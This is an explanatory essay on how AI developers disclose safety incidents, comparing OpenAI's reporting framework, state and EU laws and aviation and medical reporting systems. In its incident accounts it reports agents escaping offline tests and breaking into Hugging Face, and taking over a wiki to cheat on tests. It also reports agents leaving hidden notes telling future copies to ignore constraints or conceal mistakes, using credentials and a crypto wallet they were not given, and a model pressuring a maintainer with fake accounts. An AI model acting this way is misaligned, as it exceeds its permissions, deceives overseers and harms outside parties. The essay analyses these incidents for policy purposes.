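The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about activity inside the company's own network. Staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

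Koch and his co-authors complain that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That is true, but if OpenAI's dates are right, the company didn't yet know on 16 July that its agents were involved.

It is fairer to say that OpenAI should have known. In late May an internal team noticed that agents meant to work alone and offline were leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt and resumed the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. As at Cruise, some employees knew more than the people making the decisions. OpenAI made its public disclosure about eight weeks after the first signs.

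OpenAI had an interest in how this timeline looked, but it says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of events. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the agents' behaviour the same day. The timeline also includes the missed signs in May, which are the most damaging detail in it for OpenAI.

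After the incident, OpenAI delayed major training runs, and thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that training of its next model, Astra, stopped for two weeks while a larger run stayed on hold. Most of this disruption came from losing control of the agents, and a company that kept quiet would also have had to repair its safeguards. The disclosure itself mainly hurt OpenAI politically, through questions from Congress and a prominent place in Amodei's argument for slowing down.

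OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said that many other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. This was probably true, but it also suited OpenAI, because a company that has had an accident would rather people blamed the technology than the company.

### Anthropic, Meta and a government tester

OpenAI's announcement showed other developers what to look for. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed incidents that Amodei later described as similar but less severe. Meta also reported cases.

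In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off, so the model was less restricted than the one customers would have used. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

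When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, which was good news for Anthropic. But they also more often produced text stating that they were being tested, which may partly explain the drop in attacks.

### The German wiki

On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site, meant for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

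Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, but the complaint was about executives. It also did not say when it had learned of the wiki. Outsiders can't check the employees' claims, but if that date cleared the company, OpenAI could easily have published it. It had published a detailed timeline for Hugging Face nine days before the Reuters story.

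OpenAI defended itself by saying that the wiki incident resembled cases it had already shared, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had a point, since filling a nearly abandoned website with notes is much less serious than breaking into a company. But Ryan and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like Hugging Face, and in both cases its agents had used a shared message board to help each other cheat in tests.

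More incidents came to light that month, including the Medicare breach in Australia and one involving US government websites. Koch and his co-authors quote Altman on the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published the rules it had promised after the wiki story, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

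- a case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days
- a case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days
- a case that needs a larger investigation, usually a complex one involving outside parties, takes longer

An employee who wants to publish a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish a notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons.

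The published deadlines are an improvement because they let outsiders see when OpenAI is late. OpenAI also says it will lean towards publishing when it isn't sure how much a case matters. But everyone who decides works for OpenAI, and final appeals go to the company's leaders, whom employees had just accused of hiding the wiki incident. The slowest track also covers the cases outsiders most need to know about. The delay can be justified, since a victim may need time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it.

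OpenAI called its earlier incident disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, quotes the company's argument that decisions about AI need evidence that "people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". The framework is voluntary, however, so OpenAI still chooses which cases outsiders can examine.

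The first six cases all involved unreleased models or training runs. OpenAI found 27 places where one model had written notes telling its future self to disregard its usual constraints. Another left itself instructions to conceal mistakes. A third used someone's exposed credentials to look for earnings figures and made them up when it couldn't find them. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but one example dated from October 2025. If both dates are right, nobody at the company noticed that example for more than four months.

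*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June. The four newly disclosed ones all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. It marked two of the four as critical. In one of those, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI system that graded the agent's work did not consistently object.

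On 26 June, another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later, and took roughly two to six more weeks to disclose it. The framework can shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure, because nobody can flag a case before noticing it. To discover incidents sooner, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. It disclosed an incident from 6 October within ten days, which is encouraging but only one case.

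| Made public | Incident | How it came out | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Intrusion at Hugging Face | The victim volunteered it | Five days after agents first ran code on its servers | OpenAI could identify its own agents as the cause |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI announced it after its own alarm and Hugging Face's announcement | One day after making the connection, about eight weeks after the first signs | Delayed training, questions from Congress |
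| After 21 July | Incidents in Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review | Anthropic found them by looking back at past tests | Amodei cited them in his call for a slowdown |
| 4 September | OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Researchers and Reuters forced it | Weeks after staff knew, according to employees | Accusations of concealment, a promise of new rules |
| 16 September | Six OpenAI cases | OpenAI volunteered them after the wiki story | Up to about 11 months | Coverage as a push for transparency |
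| October | UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | The institute published an investigation | About three months | Criticism of the model's dishonesty, better results for newer models |
| By 16 October | 19 OpenAI cases in total | OpenAI volunteered them under its framework | Often months | Coverage of how late OpenAI had found them |

### The dismissed researchers

At the start of October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whose case critics used against the White House accord. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). After the three published a letter about their dismissals, OpenAI said they had violated clear policies and committed a "breach of trust", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers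 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It insisted that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

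OpenAI may have been right that the researchers broke a rule. A company that lets in outside investigators still has secrets to protect, and it may not be able to explain a breach without revealing more. But the researchers may also be right that what they shared was about safety. It is hard to judge the dismissals without knowing what information they shared and whether METR needed it.

Either way, the dismissals could weaken the reporting framework, which relies on employees to flag cases. The three wrote that the company's messages about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI's later disclosures don't show whether reporting has weakened, because the company had found most of those cases before October. Even a clear fall in reports could mean either that the agents were behaving better or that employees had become more cautious.

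### What companies tell investors

OpenAI's reports are mostly voluntary, but companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks (those a reasonable investor would consider important). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings warned of the harm that AI systems went on to cause.

They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. Two language models sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security flaws. The labels agreed closely with those of a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether the company had warned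 of that type of risk:

| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warned before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Warned only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Warned before, then dropped the warning | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never warned | 950 | 50.0% |

This test is lenient, because even a vague sentence about a company's AI counts as a warning. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole. They covered none of the 65 cases of harm to the supply of reliable information, two of 64 involving disinformation or surveillance, and two of 40 in which AI concentrated power. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish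 news sites by 60% to 80%.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this pattern just reflects which topics companies write about most. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. Companies had warned in advance of 62% of system failures, compared with 54% expected by chance, and 1% of harms to society, compared with 29% expected by chance.

Their explanation is that companies disclose a risk in their filings when it can cost them money. People may be able to sue a company that violates their privacy, but the public usually can't sue over less reliable news. The explanation fits the data, although the study did not measure what incidents cost companies, and some companies may have hidden a real financial risk.

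Companies are warning of risks more often. The share of incidents with no prior warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, with little improvement for harms to society. But a general warning is the safest kind of disclosure for a company, because it gives competitors and campaigners no particular event to use. Tesla had warned of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, though readers would learn little about any one crash from such a warning.

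The study excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither filed with the SEC during the period it covers. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, researchers will be able to compare its filings with the incidents it has described elsewhere.

### Does one disclosure lead to others?

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that one company's disclosure prompts others to check for similar behaviour. Anthropic went back to its old tests after OpenAI's announcement, and probably would not have done so that summer otherwise. The announcement showed that this kind of behaviour was possible and made it less embarrassing to admit.

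The other cases are weaker evidence. Agents at several organisations may have become capable of causing trouble at about the same time, and the UK institute's incident also happened in July. Reports would then have clustered even if no organisation had influenced another. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in the securities filings, where companies began to disclose new types of AI risk at around the same time after the release of ChatGPT, instead of following whichever company had disclosed them first.

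The record leaves out companies that looked for problems and found none, as well as those that found problems but didn't disclose them. Too few organisations are involved to estimate how often one disclosure leads to another. A detailed report seems likely to make competitors look for the same problem, but it is much less certain to make them publish what they find.

### Are candid companies punished more than silent ones?

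Two OpenAI incidents allow a rough comparison. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after realising it was involved, but others exposed the wiki incident. The wiki incident was less serious but led to a worse accusation, that the company had hidden something. OpenAI then had to explain both the agents' behaviour and its silence. This agrees with the study of cyber-attacks in which share prices fell further when outsiders exposed an attack. But the wiki story came second, when reporters were already watching OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that summer, so there were no share prices to measure investors' reactions.

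Disclosing incidents gives critics material. In July OpenAI also published an account of earlier incidents with a model that worked on long tasks. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* (2026), by a specialist in checking that systems meet their requirements, noted that the account never mentioned the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It called such an omission a classic warning sign of a failed process, a criticism OpenAI would have avoided by publishing less.

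OpenAI also got some credit. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi argued that the models were fundamentally misaligned but wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing internal use of the model and describing the problem in detail.

The larger problem is that the public learns about silent companies only when they are caught. Suppose ten companies have similar incidents. Two disclose them and lose $5 million each. Eight stay silent, of which two are caught and lose $10 million each, while the other six lose nothing. The two that were caught lost twice as much as the companies that disclosed, but the average loss among all eight silent companies was only $2.5 million, half as much as the companies that disclosed. The 2026 cases suggest that getting caught is worse than disclosing, but they can't show whether companies that stay silent lose less on average.

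### Do many small cases make each one less useful to critics?

The same July post gives some reason to think so. In it, thezvi complained that "we have become numb to all this" and now expect models to be misaligned. A critic would struggle to start a scandal over one of nineteen cases, especially one in which a model invented a citation and nobody was hurt.

However, a long list can also help critics by revealing patterns. Forlini's October article was partly about how long OpenAI had taken to find its agents' misbehaviour, which no single report could have shown. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases, from more than one source, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived people. The agent both overstepped and deceived people in 25 of them. That figure is more useful to someone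 arguing for regulation than most of the individual cases are.

A company can also use its small disclosures as a reason not to report a larger incident. OpenAI defended itself in the wiki case by pointing to its earlier disclosures, although it had not told the public that its agents had taken over someone else's website. If companies do this, the public may end up knowing less.

Nobody has yet measured whether attention to each case falls as the number of cases rises. A researcher could count the articles, lawsuits and official inquiries that followed each of OpenAI's reports and compare cases of similar severity. But with only 19 cases by mid-October, most published within a few weeks of each other, it would be hard to tell whether any drop in attention was due to fatigue or to many of the cases being minor.

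## Reporting systems that limit how reports can be used

OpenAI now publishes its incidents on a schedule, but competitors, politicians and lawyers can still use them against the company. Aviation and medicine have dealt with the same problem by limiting how reports can be used.

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of its competitors. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

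A safety report is most useful when many people read it, but each additional reader could use it against the company that wrote it. A reporting system can reduce that danger by removing names, by restricting who receives the report, or by letting everyone read it while forbidding certain uses. All three reduce what a company loses by disclosing. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if it hid an incident and was found out, and a use limit cuts the cost of disclosing from $40 million to $15 million. Disclosing then costs less on average than hiding once the chance of exposure passes 15%, instead of 40%.

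### Pilots' reports and accident reports

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year, mostly about near misses and hazards. NASA's staff can call the reporter with questions before they remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, and put many of the reports in a public database.

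The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. This kind of legal protection for people who report is called a safe harbour.

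Competitors and politicians can read the database, but they usually can't tell which airline a report is about. The public therefore can't use it to choose a safer airline. The database is also a poor guide to how often something happens, because reports could rise either because there is more danger or because people are more willing to report.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes reports that name the airline and the manufacturer. Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of a Board report, including its conclusion about the cause, as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. Competitors and legislators can still quote the report freely.

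Manufacturers can more easily lend the Board their engineers because the conclusions those engineers help it reach can't decide a lawsuit. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual records, but they have to pay experts to establish a cause that the Board may already have found. The public loses almost nothing, so most of the burden falls on victims and their families.

### Two approaches to medical errors

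In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Doctors had good reason not to write about their mistakes, because a patient's lawyer could demand the document. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analyses of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which can pool reports from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, such as evidence of a crime, lawyers can't obtain these analyses or use them in court. This protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital can't hide the record by sending a copy to one of these organisations.

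Because the reports are secret, competing hospitals and politicians get little they can use, and patients don't learn which hospitals make the most errors. The system grew slowly. By 2019 only 59% of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation, according to the health department's inspector general. The national database that the law provided for had only just published its first figures by then. There is little evidence on whether the law has reduced errors, partly because of the secrecy.

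In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about errors, apologise, and offer compensation if the care had been poor. If they thought the care had been good, they explained why and defended it. Patients could still use what they learned to sue.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used data from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the disclosure program began. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75, and total liability costs fell 59%. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

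The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling throughout Michigan in the later years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. One of the study's authors also ran the programme. Michigan's hospitals employed their doctors and insured themselves, so a single organisation could decide to apologise and pay. This would be harder at a hospital whose doctors have their own insurers. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals did use comparison hospitals, and found fewer new claims at some of the four and no worsening at any.

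The evidence that candour saves money is modest, but the evidence that it doesn't cause a surge in lawsuits is better. Michigan's approach also gave competitors little to use, because the hospitals told the injured patient and not the public. If an AI company's agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the company could likewise tell that organisation promptly. Australia's government would have benefited from such prompt notice after the Medicare breach.

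### When publicity works better

Evidence from mining supports publicizing safety records. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress then required mining companies that file with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine regulator already published these records on its website, so the law mainly brought them to the attention of investors who had not looked there.

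*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that some of the improvement came from working more slowly.

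Companies could have lowered their injury counts by reporting fewer injuries, but government inspectors write the citations, so the fall in both injuries and citations is fairly convincing evidence that safety improved. The comparison can't completely rule out some other change that affected companies that file with the SEC more than others.

Publicity worked here because the companies could not avoid producing the information, since inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year. But a near miss may go unrecorded if the pilot doesn't report it, and the threat of publicity would make pilots less likely to report.

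Publicity can also backfire when people can improve their figures without improving safety. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse.

It makes sense for a reporting system to publish information about events that outsiders can count, while protecting information that only insiders can reveal. AI incidents involve both. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion into its own servers, but only OpenAI could find the notes a model had left for itself with instructions to ignore its constraints.

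### Three state laws and the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier AI companies to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that this definition arguably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, which leaves only the fourth category. It has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them:

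| Element | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may just have used every means available, and early accounts didn't show whether they hid it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking in a closed environment and was not meant to involve a real company | It was still a hacking test, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards for it |
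| It demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe | The agents found an unknown flaw and attacked an outside company without being told to | It is a long way from this break-in to mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

Arnold and Llerena think the third element is the hardest to meet. Suppose a company's lawyer puts the chances of meeting the three elements at 50%, 80% and 30%. If the elements are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 12%, and the lawyer could reasonably advise against filing a report. Determining whether an agent was deceptive requires an investigation, but under these laws the company has to settle that question before the state hears of the incident.

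A report has to contain little more than a date and a brief summary. It could leave out how hard it was to escape the closed test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there were earlier signs. OpenAI's later account mentioned the signs its staff had missed in May, but the company included them voluntarily.

Filing such a short report takes little effort, and competitors probably won't see it. In California it goes to the state's emergency services office and is exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries. But California officials may pass reports to the governor and legislature, so politicians could still use them, and the law doesn't bar plaintiffs from seeking them in a lawsuit. By contrast, Arnold and Llerena, who single out Illinois, write that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn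 about companies' internal use of models, even with other parts of government that could act on it.

Under these systems, the public loses the chance to examine the details. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about Hugging Face came from outside government, some from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They want laws to cover surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and regulators to have the power to ask for more. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details later, and could combine and anonymise less urgent cases.

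Congress has similar proposals, but they have moved slowly. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to a federal bill because of the Hugging Face incident. This is a mild example of a politician using a disclosure, and his demand fits the incident. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one with incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

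The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a plan for companies to report accidents to a centre in the Commerce Department, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. If reporting an accident would cost a company $40 million, a single $1 million fine would hardly change its decision about whether to report.

### Europe's deadlines

Companies covered by the EU's AI Act must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, the code calls for an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the company's response, which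 is far more than the American state laws require.

The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they don't address slow detection, which was OpenAI's main problem with the agent that spent someone else's cryptocurrency. The Act also defines a serious incident by its harm, so many near misses don't count. It is less clear how the rules apply to a model that a company tests internally and never offers in Europe. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has no fixed deadlines. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties until August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

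Detailed reports cost more to prepare, and the company has to admit the cause of the incident to a regulator that can punish it. EU officials have to protect confidential information, which keeps the reports away from most competitors and politicians. Confidentiality also makes it hard to check whether a company reported on time, as the dispute over OpenAI's report to the Commission showed. Publishing only the date of each report would settle such disputes without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

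### Sharing among competitors

AI companies also share some information with each other. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving defences.

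The Forum argues that companies will stop sharing information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It therefore warns governments against rules that would automatically require companies to report any problem they share with the Forum. This worry is reasonable for near misses, though the Forum's members would also benefit if mandatory reporting stayed narrow.

The limits on use make admitting a flaw less damaging, because a competitor that used the flaw in an advertisement would be breaking the agreement. But competitors still know what was reported. In Ding's model, a confidential channel helps because the competitor never finds out about the warning, whereas the Forum sends the warning directly to competitors. A company that reports a dangerous new capability shows them how far its research has progressed, and it would be very hard to prove that one of them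 had sped up its own research as a result.

Politicians and the public see almost nothing of what members share. The Forum reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but outsiders can't check this, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear exactly how companies used the agreement. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any startup is a member, so a warning can fail to reach the companies that need it, as United's warning did.

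### The antitrust bill

If two companies agree to delay their next models for safety reasons, they are also agreeing to limit what they sell. That could break American antitrust (competition) law, so their lawyers may tell them not to discuss it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how this legal risk affects even ordinary information sharing. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had discussed how to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another model's outputs, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

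Cybersecurity offers a precedent for an antitrust exemption. In 2014 American regulators announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies were still nervous, and in 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law. The Just Security article argues that AI needs the same protection. Its writers had developed an earlier version of the proposal, and their institute advised the new bill's sponsors.

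U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about certain AI risks and help each other address them, and they could agree to delay or limit a model if they notified the Justice Department first. The risks include theft by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and AI that escapes its developers' oversight. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify under the last of these, since the bill doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The bill wouldn't cover harm to individual chatbot users.

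The bill has several safeguards against abuse:

- a company that claims the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and that safety was its exclusive purpose, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving another aim
- a company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses
- the Justice Department can ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it would probably make the risks worse

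The sponsors said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and dividing up markets. In the bill's text, that prohibition covers only information sharing, not agreements to delay a model. Companies that used a delay to divide up a market would still fail the test of exclusive purpose. But joint delays pose the greatest risk to competition, and the sponsors could easily extend the prohibition to them.

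The bill would remove the risk of an antitrust suit over sharing, but a company that told competitors about an incident could still face lawsuits from victims and questions from Congress. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI hopes that companies will "lose the excuse for staying silent". That may happen, although OpenAI has already given up that excuse. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company was working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

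The public would lose the most from the bill's secrecy. The Justice Department would have to withhold the companies' notices, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn that the leading companies had agreed to hold back their models, and without knowing that, they couldn't challenge the agreement in court. Publishing a short summary a few months later would reduce this problem while protecting the details of a security flaw.

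Some antitrust experts think an exemption is the wrong approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected their views in November, and most preferred guidance from regulators. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead engineers to design dangerous structures, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

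Guidance would be quicker to write and easier to change, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for broad protection for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration was hostile to a wider exemption.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where the online bill tracker PolicySoup still lists it (*S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*). Its supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, and Representative Bob Latta offered similar wording in the House. In mid-September, however, Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

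### Can confidentiality shelter negligence?

The main objection to these protections is that a careless company could use them to conceal its failures. A hospital could send its analysis of a surgeon's repeated mistakes to a patient safety organisation and let the surgeon carry on operating. Worried about secrecy, Florida's voters passed a constitutional amendment in 2004 giving patients access to hospitals' records of harmful incidents. Hospitals later argued that the federal law of 2005 overrode it. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled against them, holding that the federal law did not protect records that Florida required hospitals to keep.

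Defenders of these limits can argue that a good system protects the report but not the underlying facts. Jurors can still see crash investigators' factual records or a patient's chart. Protection can also exclude serious fault. NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes, and the FAA refuses to waive penalties for deliberate violations. Many of these reports would not exist without protection, so plaintiffs often lose nothing when they cannot use them.

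The first reply is weaker for AI because the logs of an AI agent may exist only on the developer's computers, and the developer may be free to delete them, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage that investigators can examine. To protect reports without sheltering negligence, a law would also have to make companies keep the original logs and give courts and inspectors access to them.

Lawsuits can also produce safety information that no reporting system collects. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the project with practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. If the law had kept those cases out of court, there would have been fewer files to study.

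Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's. Many of them work in insurance and would benefit from the data. Still, combining the two answers much of the objection to confidential reporting, because a company could not use the database to avoid disclosing a serious accident.

But anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands, while only a handful of companies could have an unreleased model capable of breaking out of a test and into another company's servers. Competitors' engineers could probably guess which company it was. The database could protect the company by waiting a few months to publish the report or by combining several cases, but other developers may need to look for the same flaw immediately.
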